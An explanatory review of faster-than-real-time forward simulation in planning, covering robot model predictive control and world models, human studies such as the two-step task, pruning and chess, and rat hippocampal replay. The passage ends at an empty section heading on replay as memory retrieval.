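# Simulating Actions Before Taking Them: Faster-than-Real-Time Planning in Humans and Machines, and How Reliable It Is

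## What internal forward simulation is and why its speed matters

Internal forward simulation means running a model of the world forward from the present state to predict the outcome of a possible action. An agent can simulate several actions, compare the predicted outcomes and take the action with the best one. Engineers have built robots and AI systems that choose actions this way. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed that people and some other animals do too, though they disagree about how routinely. The simulation has to finish before the moment for acting has passed, so it generally must run faster than the events it predicts.

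### The planning loop

A small wheeled robot, for example, might have to drive down a corridor where other robots are moving. It first estimates the present state, which includes its own position and the positions and headings of the others. It then lists candidate actions, such as thirty spots it could drive to. To simulate each one, it uses a *transition model*, the part of an agent that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The robot uses the model to predict the state a moment after it starts the first candidate action, then feeds that state back into the model to predict the next one, and so on. One simulated sequence of states and actions is a *rollout*, and the *horizon* is how far ahead the rollout runs, in steps or seconds. Each rollout then receives a *value estimate*, a score that here would be high for progress down the corridor and very low for a near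 collision. The robot starts on the action with the best score, then estimates the state again and repeats the process.

In the simplest version of the planning problem, which Geffner (2013) calls classical planning in *Computational Models of Planning*, the agent knows the starting state exactly and every action has one certain result. It can therefore plan a complete sequence of actions and carry it out without observing the results. A robot in a busy corridor cannot do this, so it relies on *replanning*, which means executing only the first part of a plan, observing the result, and planning again. Engineers call the usual form model predictive control. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that optimises a sequence of *h* actions, executes the first *k*, observes the new state and starts over. If *h* is 20 and *k* is 1, the planner works out the other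 nineteen actions only to evaluate the first, and the robot will probably never carry them out as planned.

Engineers can build a transition model by writing down the physics or by training it on data. A transition model learned from data, often images or video, is called a *world model*.

### Planning and habit

An agent can also choose without simulating anything. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who drive the same route to work almost without thinking, but can plan a detour when they hear of a traffic jam.

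Suppose that the usual road is closed. A driver who makes *model-free* choices does what was rewarded before. This driver has a high stored value for the left turn at the lights, and hearing about the closure doesn't change it. The value falls only after the driver has turned left, met the barrier and arrived late, and then only in part. In the standard formula, which Held and colleagues also use, the stored value of an action moves a fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, and that fraction is called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.2, a stored value of 10 and an outcome of 0 each time, the value falls to 8 after one trip and 6.4 after two. If the other road has a value of 7, the driver meets the barrier twice before switching. *Model-based* choice relies on predicting consequences, so a driver who uses it can remove the closed road from a mental map and plan a new route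 before leaving the house.

Planning is more flexible than habit but takes more effort. Few people would rely wholly on either, and Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the two as the ends of what is probably a spectrum. Held and colleagues represent a person's place on it with a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, which they estimate from the person's choices in a two-step task. Their formula adds *w* times the model-based value of an action to (1 − *w*) times its model-free value.

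### From Craik's model in the head to Dennett's Popperian creatures

The best-known early statement of the idea is in *The Nature of Explanation*, by the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943). Craik wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. By a model he meant any physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time, whatever it looks like. The advantages of a model were "cheapness, speed, and convenience". For example, designers working on the liner Queen Mary used a model in a tank instead of trying out hull shapes on full-sized liners.

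Craik's other example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that added oscillations of different frequencies to give the height of the water at a port. According to the Science Museum Group's *William Thomson's Tide Predicting Machine, 1872* (Thomson later became Lord Kelvin), the machine could draw a harbour's tidal curve for a year in about four hours. *Speed-up* is simulated time divided by the time the simulation takes, so the speed-up here was 8,760 hours divided by 4 hours, or about 2,190. Craik offered the comparison with brains as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty. He also warned that any working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it models.

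Half a century later, the philosopher Daniel Dennett placed the idea in a sequence of imaginary creatures in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994). Darwinian creatures have their behaviour fixed at birth, and natural selection tests it. Skinnerian creatures try actions out in the world and repeat the ones that succeed, which works as long as an early mistake does not kill them. Popperian creatures first test their options in an "inner environment" and reject the worst. Dennett named them after Karl Popper, who remarked that such a design "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Geffner matches these three creatures to the three ways of determining an artificial agent's responses: a programmer can fix them, the agent can learn them by trial and error, or it can compute them from a model.

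Dennett required only that the inner environment contain a good deal of information about the world and mostly favour actions that would turn out well. A stored list of dangers, checked before every move, might meet both requirements without any rollout. Showing that an animal rejects bad options in advance is therefore weaker evidence of forward simulation than showing that it runs through their consequences in order. This difference matters when interpreting the experiments on people and rats.

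### How fast is fast enough

Kelvin's machine had one future to draw and no pressing deadline. An agent that is choosing has several futures to get through and not much time. If it runs its rollouts one after another, the speed-up it needs is

**speed-up = candidates × horizon ÷ decision deadline**

with the horizon and the deadline both in seconds. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, give real values for a corridor robot like the one above. It reconsidered its action about twice a second, which set a deadline of half a second. The robots moved at up to about 0.1 metres per second, so a warning one metre ahead meant simulating 10 seconds. Thirty candidates at 10 seconds each come to 300 simulated seconds, and fitting those into half a second takes a speed-up of 600. That was roughly what their simulator could do, so thirty candidates used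 up the whole budget.

The table shows how varying one factor at a time affects these figures. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a second, except in the row with coarser steps.

| Setting | Speed-up needed | Model steps per second, per processor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 candidates, 10 s ahead, 0.5 s deadline | 600 | 6,000 |
| 10 candidates | 200 | 2,000 |
| Horizon of 5 s | 300 | 3,000 |
| Steps of half a second | 600 | 1,200 |
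| 30 processors, one rollout each | 20 | 200 |

With coarser steps, the agent still has to simulate 300 seconds, so the speed-up stays at 600, but reaching it takes less computation.

Each way of saving computation has a drawback. An agent that considers fewer candidates may leave out the good one. Blum and colleagues reduced theirs by ignoring destinations and other robots outside an area around the robot. In the physical trials, the robot ran about nine simulations per time step, which at 10 seconds each requires a speed-up of about 180. With a shorter horizon, the agent misses problems further ahead but also avoids relying on its least reliable predictions. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists shortening the horizon as the most widely adopted remedy for prediction errors that grow along a rollout. Coarse time steps can miss a brief contact between two objects.

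Running rollouts in parallel has done the most for robotics in recent years. *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that a planner for a four-legged robot used a graphics processor to complete 10,000 rollouts of 12 steps in under 20 milliseconds, while another planner, on an ordinary processor, ran 30 to 50 rollouts per plan at 100 plans a second. Parallel hardware makes it easier to add rollouts than to lengthen them, because each step of a rollout has to wait for the step before. In *Do My Samples Help?*, Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) found that planning time for a robot arm rose roughly in line with the number of simulated steps, but much more slowly with the number of parallel rollouts. For one pushing task, a single graphics processor sustained about 14,000 rollouts, ten times a second. They measured this in simulation and treat it as an upper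 limit for the real arm.

A longer deadline also lowers the required speed-up, but the world changes while the planner computes. Dierking and colleagues' controller therefore first simulates the observed state forward by the measured delay, so that planning starts from the state expected when the command takes effect.

The budget still matters despite better processors, because models have grown too. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World models*, complain that discussion of learned models focuses on realistic video and overlooks the limits under which a robot has to act. They would judge a model by how much it improves decisions per unit of computing, and in their view the system must decide for itself how far ahead to simulate.

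### Running every moment quickly, or skipping moments

A simulation can achieve a speed-up of 600 by computing every moment at 600 times the natural pace, as physics simulators do, or by leaving out most of the moments.

Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, built models that can skip intermediate states, whereas an ordinary transition model predicts only the next state. The models learn to predict directly the state in which a process would end if it had probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step, where γ is a number below 1. A prediction reaches 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead on average, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The planner chains several of these jumps, each under a different ready-made skill. On long simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, it achieved an average relative improvement of 200% over planning one action at a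 time.

The predictions then leave out what happens between two states, so a collision there would go unnoticed. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* uses two models to address this. A coarse model covers stretches of up to four seconds in two predictions and supplies an intermediate target, and a fine model works out the individual movements needed to reach it. On long tasks, using both took as little as a third of the computing needed to plan with the fine model alone.

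The same ambiguity affects measurements on people and animals. Researchers measure *temporal compression*, which is an event's duration divided by the duration of its replay in memory, imagination or neural activity. Someone who replays a ten-minute walk in one minute shows a compression of 10, whether they replayed the whole walk at ten times the pace or only a tenth of it at normal pace. Imagination is not always faster than action. *Representation as Internal Simulation* (Svensson, Morse and Ziemke, 2009) cites experiments in which imagining a movement took about as long as making it. At that rate, comparing three ways of reaching for a cup would take about three times as long as reaching for it.

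### Four places where a planner can go wrong

A fast simulation can produce an answer in time to act on it, but the answer can still be wrong because of errors in the starting state, the predicted change, the scoring or the search.

Even a perfect model will predict the wrong future if the agent is mistaken about the current state. In one test by Dierking and colleagues, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block after a moving target while repeatedly hiding the block from the camera. The planner used 9,600 rollouts each time, and its position errors were larger when it tried 9,600 different pushes from one best guess of the block's position than when it tried 600 pushes from each of 16 plausible positions. In another test, the arm balanced a ball on a plate but reacted too late because the simulated ball started out rolling too slowly. Letting the simulation settle for 12 steps before scoring fixed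 this, whereas skipping those steps and using the time saved to try more candidates and replan twice as often did not.

Even when the agent starts from the right state, its transition model can predict the wrong change. When the same arm struck a puck towards a target, a wrong value for friction made the puck stop well short of the target or run well past it, and the arm could not correct the puck's path after the strike. In the pushing and balancing tasks, moderate errors in mass and friction had little effect because the arm replanned 10 or 20 times a second and corrected each error while it was small.

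A prediction can also be wrong only in its timing. Svensson and colleagues had a simulated robot drive around a square of corridors using its own predictions instead of its sensors. The predictions stayed fairly accurate for about 800 steps, or roughly four laps. After that, the robot still predicted corners, but at the wrong times.

Accurate predictions still lead to bad choices if the planner scores the predicted outcomes by the wrong criteria. Blum and colleagues point out that a robot that looks far enough ahead and weighs all future dangers equally will predict danger from almost every action, and so stand still. They suggest giving less weight to distant dangers. Their own robot's short horizon had the same effect.

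The agent's search may miss the best action. Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. Geffner calculates that a problem with 100 yes-or-no facts has more than 10³⁰ possible states, and a computer generating ten million of them a second would need over 10²³ seconds. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal (such as straight-line distance on a road map), to examine promising states first.

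Extra candidate actions help with the search but do little for the other three. They can even do harm, because a planner that tries more actions is more likely to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) discusses this failure alongside the growth of errors over a rollout.

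## People choosing moves in planning tasks and board games

Psychologists cannot watch someone plan, so they set problems in which predicting consequences and relying on habit lead to different choices. They then infer from each person's choices which method that person probably used.

### The two-step task

The most influential of these problems is the two-step task from *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011). Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. Each round began with a choice between two boxes, A and B. Box A led to one screen (call it pink) 70% of the time and to another (blue) 30% of the time. Box B had the reverse percentages. Each screen offered two more boxes, each with its own probability of paying out money, between 25% and 75%. The payout probabilities drifted from round to round, so players had to keep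 learning, but the 70/30 links stayed fixed. Players knew that each first box led mainly to one screen, but had to discover which.

Rounds in which a reward follows a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose every value estimate and the learning rate are 0.5. A player picks A, a rare transition leads to the blue screen, and the player picks a box there and wins.

A model-free learner credits the first choice with the win. It raises the value of A halfway from 0.5 to 1, to 0.75, and leaves B at 0.5, so it picks A again. A model-based learner raises the value of the winning blue box to 0.75, then uses the transition probabilities to calculate the value of each first choice. Box A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and box B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. This learner switches to B, which leads to the blue screen more often.

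| Learner, after a win on the blue screen | Value of A | Value of B | Likely next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |
| Model-based | 0.575 | 0.675 | B |
| Mixture, 39% model-based | 0.68 | 0.57 | A, but less firmly |

The last row uses the median weight that Daw and colleagues estimated for their players, 39% model-based and 61% model-free. A player with that mixture usually stays with A, but the gap between the boxes is 0.11, compared with 0.19 if the same win had followed a common transition. In the actual choices, too, a win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, and a rare transition weakened or reversed that effect. Individually, 14 of the 17 players showed a clear effect of reward, 10 showed the effect of transitions that planning predicts, and 7 showed both.

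Most later experiments have also found mixtures, in varying proportions. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, reports a mean model-based weight of 0.63.

The task shows that people use a transition model, but they only have to plan one transition ahead, and a player could weigh 70% against 30% without imagining any sequence of events. The player might also have simulated the outcomes earlier. In their 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out that people often simulate outcomes while deciding, but can also do so when a reward arrives or while resting between rounds. A player who updates their estimates of both first boxes straight after the win doesn't need to simulate anything when the next round begins.

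### Habits that look like planning

A learner with no transition model can also produce the model-based pattern, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed with artificial players in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* In their simplified version of the task, the common transition had a probability of 80%, and each screen had a single box. One screen paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped from time to time.

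One of the artificial players followed four rules. It chose A after a win on the pink screen or a loss on the blue screen, and B after a win on blue or a loss on pink. A model-free learner can acquire these rules by trial and error, because each of them tends to lead to wins. In the example above, the rule for a win on blue leads to B, which is also the planner's choice. Another artificial player kept a running estimate of which screen was currently more likely to give a win, and always made the same choice when it favored a given screen. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked very similar to the planner's.

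Researchers can often tell these players apart. The four rules depend only on the previous round, whereas a planner's choices reflect several earlier rounds, and statistical fitting could distinguish the other imitator from a true planner. The four rules also produced only a weak effect in the original version of the task, where rewards were noisier. Akam and colleagues accept that people who have been told how the task works try to plan. They worry more about animals, which train for much longer and so have more chance to pick up such rules.

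*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes another safeguard, a version of the task in which common transitions occasionally become rare and rare ones common. After such a change, a fixed rule such as "after a win on blue, choose B" starts to fail, while a planner only has to update the transition model.

Another weakness of the original task is that planning wins no more rounds than model-free learning. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won 55.7% of rounds and the best model-free learner 55.8%, against 50% for random choice. In the simplified version, the planner won 64.9% and the model-free learner 59.4%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found by simulation that planning does not improve performance in the original task. A player who plans only part of the time may therefore be right that more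 planning isn't worth the effort, and the 39% could underestimate how much the same person would plan if planning won more rounds.

Momennejad (2017) studied a method between habit and planning called the successor representation, in which a person stores predictions of which states usually follow each action and combines them with the current value of those states. Suppose a driver has learned that the left turn at the lights leads past a bakery. If the bakery starts giving away bread, the left turn becomes more attractive at once. But if a road between the lights and the bakery closes, the stored prediction is out of date, and the driver may still turn left. In two behavioural studies, people likewise adjusted well when rewards changed and less well when the sequence of events changed. Some choices that look like planning may therefore come from looking up an old prediction, with no rollout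 at the time.

### Plans that look like habit

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a person can plan carefully with a wrong idea of the task. Suppose the player who went from A to the blue screen concludes that A now leads mainly to blue. After winning there, this player plans to return to blue and so picks A, as the model-free learner does. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that relied too heavily on the latest transition, and it too showed a strong effect of reward.

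Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that misunderstandings of this sort explain much of the apparent habit. According to their own account, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they had set out to study something else. Rewards in an earlier experiment had effects that neither kind of learning could explain, and they concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task. They replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities in the instructions with a story in which physical causes led to effects, and the signs of model-free learning disappeared.

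That result has only partly held up. Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that better instructions strengthen planning. They still found a significant effect of reward, which grew when conditions helped people associate a particular stimulus with a particular response. Habit would explain that increase, but it is not obvious that misunderstanding the rules would.

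Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) had 67 healthy volunteers play a simplified version with no explanation, so they had to discover from experience how the keys and circles on the screen worked. After three sessions of 300 rounds, only 10 showed clear signs of model-based choice. The researchers then explained the structure to 41 of the others, and 21 of them began to plan in the next session, compared with one of the 16 who continued without an explanation.

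These volunteers had learned more than their choices showed. Even in the first session, they pressed the next key in about 399 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 milliseconds after a rare one. They were already preparing for the likely screen, yet most did not use that knowledge to choose between the first two circles. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, because in a slower version only 3 of 20 people showed model-based choice before the explanation. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested three models in which people planned with mistaken beliefs, but all three fitted the early choices worse than standard models of habit and planning.

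Misunderstanding therefore explains some, but not all, of the apparent habit, and probably explains more of it when the instructions are confusing. People plan much more readily with a transition model that someone has explained to them than with one they must discover for themselves.

### How people limit the search

People can easily examine every sequence of two choices between two buttons, but *K* options at each of *N* steps give *K*ᴺ sequences, so eight such choices give 256. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, designed a task to find out which sequences people ignore. Players used two buttons to move between six boxes on a screen. Every move had a fixed destination and a fixed gain or loss, and players had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. On half of the trials, they had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any of it carried out, so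 they could not react to each new position.

One three-move route began with a loss of 140, followed by a loss of 20 and a gain of 140, for a total of −20. Another route reached the same total without the large loss, and players reliably took it. For other groups of players, the researchers reduced the large loss to 100 or 70, so the route through it totaled +20 or +50 and became the best one. Players could find this route when the problem was three moves long. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, players tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed.

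Huys and colleagues call this pruning: a person stops following a branch as soon as it reaches a large loss. In the three-move problem, pruning nearly halves the number of sequences to examine. It loses no money if another route is equally good, but people continued to prune even when it did lose them money.

The researchers fitted models that allowed for players disliking losses or being unable to look that far ahead, and still found an extra tendency to stop the search after a large loss. A model that searched every branch to the end predicted 77% of choices, compared with 91% for a model that included both this pruning and a learned attraction to boxes that had usually been followed by rewards.

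That attraction led players into a mistake. From one of the boxes, they could pay 20 to reach a position one move away from the large gain. With two or more moves left, they did so about 90% of the time. With only one move left, paying 20 could not lead to the gain, and the other button would have earned them 20, but they still paid about 40% of the time. The move's usual outcome swayed their choice even when they had to predict only one step ahead.

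People also limit how far ahead they plan. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a task in which a lattice of discs scrolls down a touchscreen and the player traces a path through the largest ones. People seemed to plan several steps ahead. When they had to reduce their planning effort, they preferred to look less far ahead or replan less often rather than make their calculations less precise.

The review also covers plan-until-habit, a theory in which a person simulates a few steps and then adds a stored value for everything beyond them. A driver might imagine two routes as far as the second junction, at 4 minutes and 7 minutes, and remember that the rest usually takes 15 minutes on the first and 10 on the second. The totals are 19 and 17, so the driver takes the second route despite its slower start. Simulating beyond the second junction is worthwhile only if it could change the decision and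 the improvement would justify the extra time. In simulations, this scheme reproduces several patterns in people's behaviour, including shallower planning under time pressure and a gradual shift to habit with practice. It is less reliable when something has changed beyond the simulated steps. If roadworks have slowed the last part of the second route, the remembered 10 minutes is wrong, and simulating the first two junctions more carefully will not reveal the error.

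Some people do not look past the immediate choice. In *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making*, Deng, Kellen and Hotaling (2026) gave 50 people problems with two choices in a row and chance events after each, designed to distinguish people who plan ahead from those who don't. In a simplified example, going left leads to a later choice between 80 points and 10, and going right leads to a choice between 60 and 50. Someone who expects to choose well later goes left for the 80, while someone who treats the later choice as a coin toss compares averages of 45 and 55 and goes right.

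The participants made the right final choice 96% of the time in the full-sized problems, but their first choice matched the best plan only 44% of the time. Models that simulate the later choice best described 52% of the people, and models that treat it as a coin toss best described the rest. When Deng and colleagues allowed for a change of method during the session, they estimated that 25 people had planned from the start, 12 had begun to plan partway through, and 13 had never planned. In the fitted models, the people who planned ran repeated, noisy simulations of what might follow and tended to settle on a first move after less evidence than they required for the final one.

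### 4-in-a-row and chess

Board games require planning much further ahead. 4-in-a-row is a version of noughts and crosses played on a 4-by-9 board, in which the first player to line up four pieces wins. It has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which the game is still going, so nobody can examine them all.

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model that predicts people's moves in this game quite accurately. It gives each position a quick score by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with a gap. It then searches the most promising moves and the opponent's best replies, extending the line of play that currently looks best and dropping low-scoring moves. To imitate human mistakes, the model adds random error to the scores and sometimes omits a pattern. When researchers fit the model to individual players, experts appear to search deeper than novices and overlook fewer patterns.

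Search depth here is estimated from a model, since nobody observes the search. A player who judges positions better could choose the same strong move after a shorter search. How well the model can separate depth from judgement depends on how well its list of patterns captures what players notice.

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much chess skill depends on searching ahead and how much on recognising good moves. In 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. He found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched, but stronger players were better at reconstructing a position from memory. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions to the memory test. Players reconstructed real positions better than scrambled ones, which suggested that they remember familiar groups of pieces. On this view,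 experts choose moves mostly by recognising good ones.

Other experiments support the idea that experts search more deeply than novices. Time pressure and counting backwards while playing both hurt experts more than novices, as expected if experts rely more on looking ahead. Some direct comparisons have found that experts search differently from novices, but others have not. One compromise is that search improves as a novice becomes an expert, while the final step to grandmaster depends on recognition. Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that there is still no step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess.

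Researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much players could gain by thinking in each position of 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. They based the estimate on how much better the move found by a deep search was than the move found by a shallow one. Players spent more time on positions where thinking would help more, and the effect was larger for stronger players. So people seem to have some sense of when looking ahead will help, even before they have done it. Because these were ordinary games that people had chosen to play, they are better evidence about life outside the laboratory than a task with coloured boxes. However, clock times cannot show what a player was thinking about.

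### When to stop and think

Deciding whether to think could take an agent as much effort as the thinking itself. Neuroscientists have built a neural network that learns to make this decision, and compared its pauses with those of 94 people in an online maze.

The maze was a 4-by-4 grid of squares with walls, and a player who walked off one edge reappeared at the opposite one. In each 20-second round, players searched for a hidden reward. Each time they found it, the game moved them to a random square and they had to find their way back, earning more for each return. The researchers estimated thinking time by subtracting each person's normal delay in seeing and responding, which they measured in rounds that displayed the best path. People thought longest before the first step of a new route and when they were far from the goal.

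At every step, the network could either move or run a rollout of up to eight imagined moves. A real move took 400 milliseconds of the round, and a rollout took 120. A full rollout therefore covered 3.2 seconds of movement in 0.12 seconds, about 27 times faster, although the researchers chose these times rather than measuring them in their players. The network then received the imagined moves, and whether they reached the goal, as extra input for its next decision.

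The network learned when to pause over eight million practice rounds, because a rollout that improved the route saved more time than it used. After training, rollouts made up about 30% of its steps. They were most common early in a route and far from the goal, where people also hesitated.

The match with individual thinking times was weaker. A person's thinking time had a correlation of 0.19 with the network's probability of running a rollout in the same situation, and 0.27 with distance from the goal. After controlling for distance, the correlation with rollout probability was 0.07, which is above chance but accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation. The experiment is good evidence that people think longer where it tends to help, but much weaker evidence that they use rollouts like the network's, since any method that works through a route one square at a time would take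 longer on a long route. Brain recordings can help distinguish rollouts from these other methods.

### What "routinely" could mean

People clearly can simulate several steps ahead. Players in the pruning task entered whole sequences in advance, and a search through future moves explained their choices far better than habit did. But in the laboratory, many people who can plan do not. About half of the people in the experiment by Deng and colleagues planned their later choice, and only 10 of 67 people planned in the two-step task without instructions.

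Neither figure estimates how often people plan in daily life. Laboratory tasks probably underestimate planning in one respect, because they use meaningless symbols and unfamiliar links, while most people already know where the roads in their town lead. But the tasks also give people a clear goal, few distractions and a reason to think, which everyday life often does not. The weight from the two-step task measures only how strongly each method influences choices in that task, so a weight of 39% does not mean that a person plans 39% of the time.

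The psychologist Gary Klein studied how people such as fire commanders make decisions under pressure. In his recognition-primed decision model, as Deng and colleagues summarise it, people decide quickly when the stakes are high by simulating options and taking the first one that seems satisfactory. A commander might recognise a type of fire, think of the usual way to attack it, and imagine the crew going in. If nothing goes wrong in the simulation, the crew goes in. If the stairs would probably collapse, the commander changes the plan or thinks of another.

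This takes much less simulation than comparing many options. If the commander has 10 seconds to decide and needs to imagine the next 60, simulating one option means running at 6 times real speed, and simulating five means running at 30 times. But the commander needs enough experience to think of a good option early. If a bad option comes to mind first and looks acceptable in imagination, the commander will never get to the better one. Klein relied largely on experts' own accounts of past incidents, and people can be wrong about how they reached a decision. Still, his model shows how simulation could be a regular part of expert work even if experts rarely compare several imagined futures.

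*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* uses making tea to explain the proposal that practice joins separate actions into a single unit, which then runs with little further thought. Putting a teabag in the pot, pouring in hot water and later filling a cup become one unit, "make tea". Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, used a two-stage task to test the idea that planning selects among such units. If two actions have become one sequence, choosing the first should lead to the second, whatever screen appears in between. They present their results as evidence for this idea.

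Habit almost certainly produces most of people's movements, and the difficulty people had in planning without instructions also suggests this. But someone who considers whether there is time for tea before a train, and then makes it without thinking, has planned the choice even though the actions that follow are habitual. Simulation could therefore precede few movements and still affect which habits people carry out, particularly when a familiar route is closed or a game reaches a critical position.

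## Rats at a maze junction, and similar brain signals in people

Choices alone often cannot show whether an animal used a rollout, so neuroscientists also record its brain activity while it chooses. Much of their evidence comes from rats in mazes, because certain cells in a rat's brain reveal which place the brain is representing, and this is not always the rat's actual location.

### How researchers decode a position

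The psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats that had explored a maze could work out shortcuts to a reward, and new routes when the old ones were blocked. He proposed that the brain holds a cognitive map, an internal model that predicts where an action will lead. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery of *place cells* as the first evidence of such a map in neurons. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place.

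To decode a position, researchers first record how often each cell fires in each part of the maze. They then calculate how likely a short stretch of activity would be at each place. Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second at the junction and twice a second in the left arm, and cell B does the opposite. During 20 milliseconds, B fires once and A stays silent. If both cells fire at random around their usual rates, this pattern is ten times as likely in the left arm as at the junction. If those are the only two places and neither is favoured beforehand, the left arm has a probability of 91%. If B fires twice, the probability rises to 99%. When the rat is standing at the junction, researchers interpret such a result as its brain representing the left arm.

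Real decoders use many more cells. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded about 105 place cells per rat, and their decoder had a median error of 13 centimetres when it used 200 milliseconds of activity at a time. To follow fast sequences, they had to use windows of 14 to 28 milliseconds, which contain far fewer spikes. Researchers can't check a decoded position against the rat's real one when the two are supposed to differ, and this kind of decoder always returns some place in the maze, whatever the cells are doing. They therefore compare each decoded sequence with sequences decoded after shuffling the cells, and keep it only if the shuffled ones are rarely as orderly.

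### Sweeps during movement and replay during pauses

As a rat moves, electrical activity in its hippocampus rises and falls 6 to 12 times a second. Within each cycle of this *theta rhythm*, the decoded position starts at or behind the rat and sweeps ahead of it. A theta sweep therefore lasts a sixth of a second at most. A sweep that covered half a metre in 125 milliseconds would have a temporal compression of 8 if the rat needed a second to run that far. Sweeps reach further when the rat runs faster or has further to go.

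Replay is a brief burst of brain activity that represents a sequence of places other than the animal's current location. It happens mostly when an animal pauses, rests or sleeps, and tends to coincide with sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of highly synchronised activity in the hippocampus. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, found replays in rats that lasted about 104 milliseconds on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. A rat running at half a metre a second would take two seconds to cover one metre, so a replay of that metre lasting 104 milliseconds would be about 19 times faster than the run.

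Compression can also vary within one animal. Forli, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* that replays in Egyptian fruit bats typically lasted about 358 milliseconds, whether the flight was short or long. Short flights took 2.15 seconds on average and long ones 3.85, so the replays ran about 6 and 11 times faster than the flights. On long flights, the cells' place fields were larger and further apart, so a similar number of cells covered the route. The bats' brains apparently fitted a longer flight into the same time by using coarser steps, as a robot's planner can.

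At these speeds, a rat could simulate several routes while it is at a junction. It is harder to establish whether the rat uses these simulations to choose a route.

### Sequences that match the next move

Rats at a junction sometimes stop and look back and forth before choosing. Redish (2016), in *Vicarious trial and error*, explains that psychologists in the 1930s gave this behavior the name in the paper's title, which implied that the rat was thinking about the future. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from the hippocampus while rats made decisions in T-shaped mazes. The position decoded from these recordings swept down one arm and then the other, and it ran ahead of the rat more than behind it.

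This looks very much like one rollout for each candidate action, but the sweeps may occur even without a difficult decision. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found activity that alternated between two upcoming paths at 8 cycles a second. According to Quanta Magazine, the left turn appeared in one theta cycle and the right turn in the next, though the same path occasionally persisted. Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that the alternation grew stronger as rats approached the decision point, but did not appear to directly control which path they took. Regular alternation is compatible with planning, since a planner must generate both options before comparing them, but it is not evidence that the rats compared them.

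Pfeiffer and Foster provided some of the strongest evidence that replay reflects what an animal is about to do. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate among 36 wells in an arena two metres square. After finding some at an unpredictable well, a rat could get more at a "home" well, which changed only from day to day. For the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable wells never repeated, so every trip home had a new combination of start and finish.

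When a rat paused away from home, its replays ended at the home well more often than at any other. They also matched the path the rat was about to take more closely than the one it had just taken, even during the first 19 trials. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the replays were not just showing whatever lay in front of them. When a rat went somewhere other than home, the replay still matched its next path, and the home well featured less. If replays always ended up at a favourite place, home should have featured just as much on those occasions.

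Other results support the same conclusion. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, sequences in the three seconds before an animal set off differed according to its destination. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* reports that rat replays resembled the rollouts of the neural network that learned when to pause in a maze. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes a finding by Singer and colleagues that, in a two-choice maze, forward replay just before a choice showed the correct path more often than the wrong one. But those rats were already choosing correctly more than 85% of the time, so the correct path was also the one they had usually taken and been rewarded for. A strong memory of that path could explain the result.

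### Replay as memory retrieval

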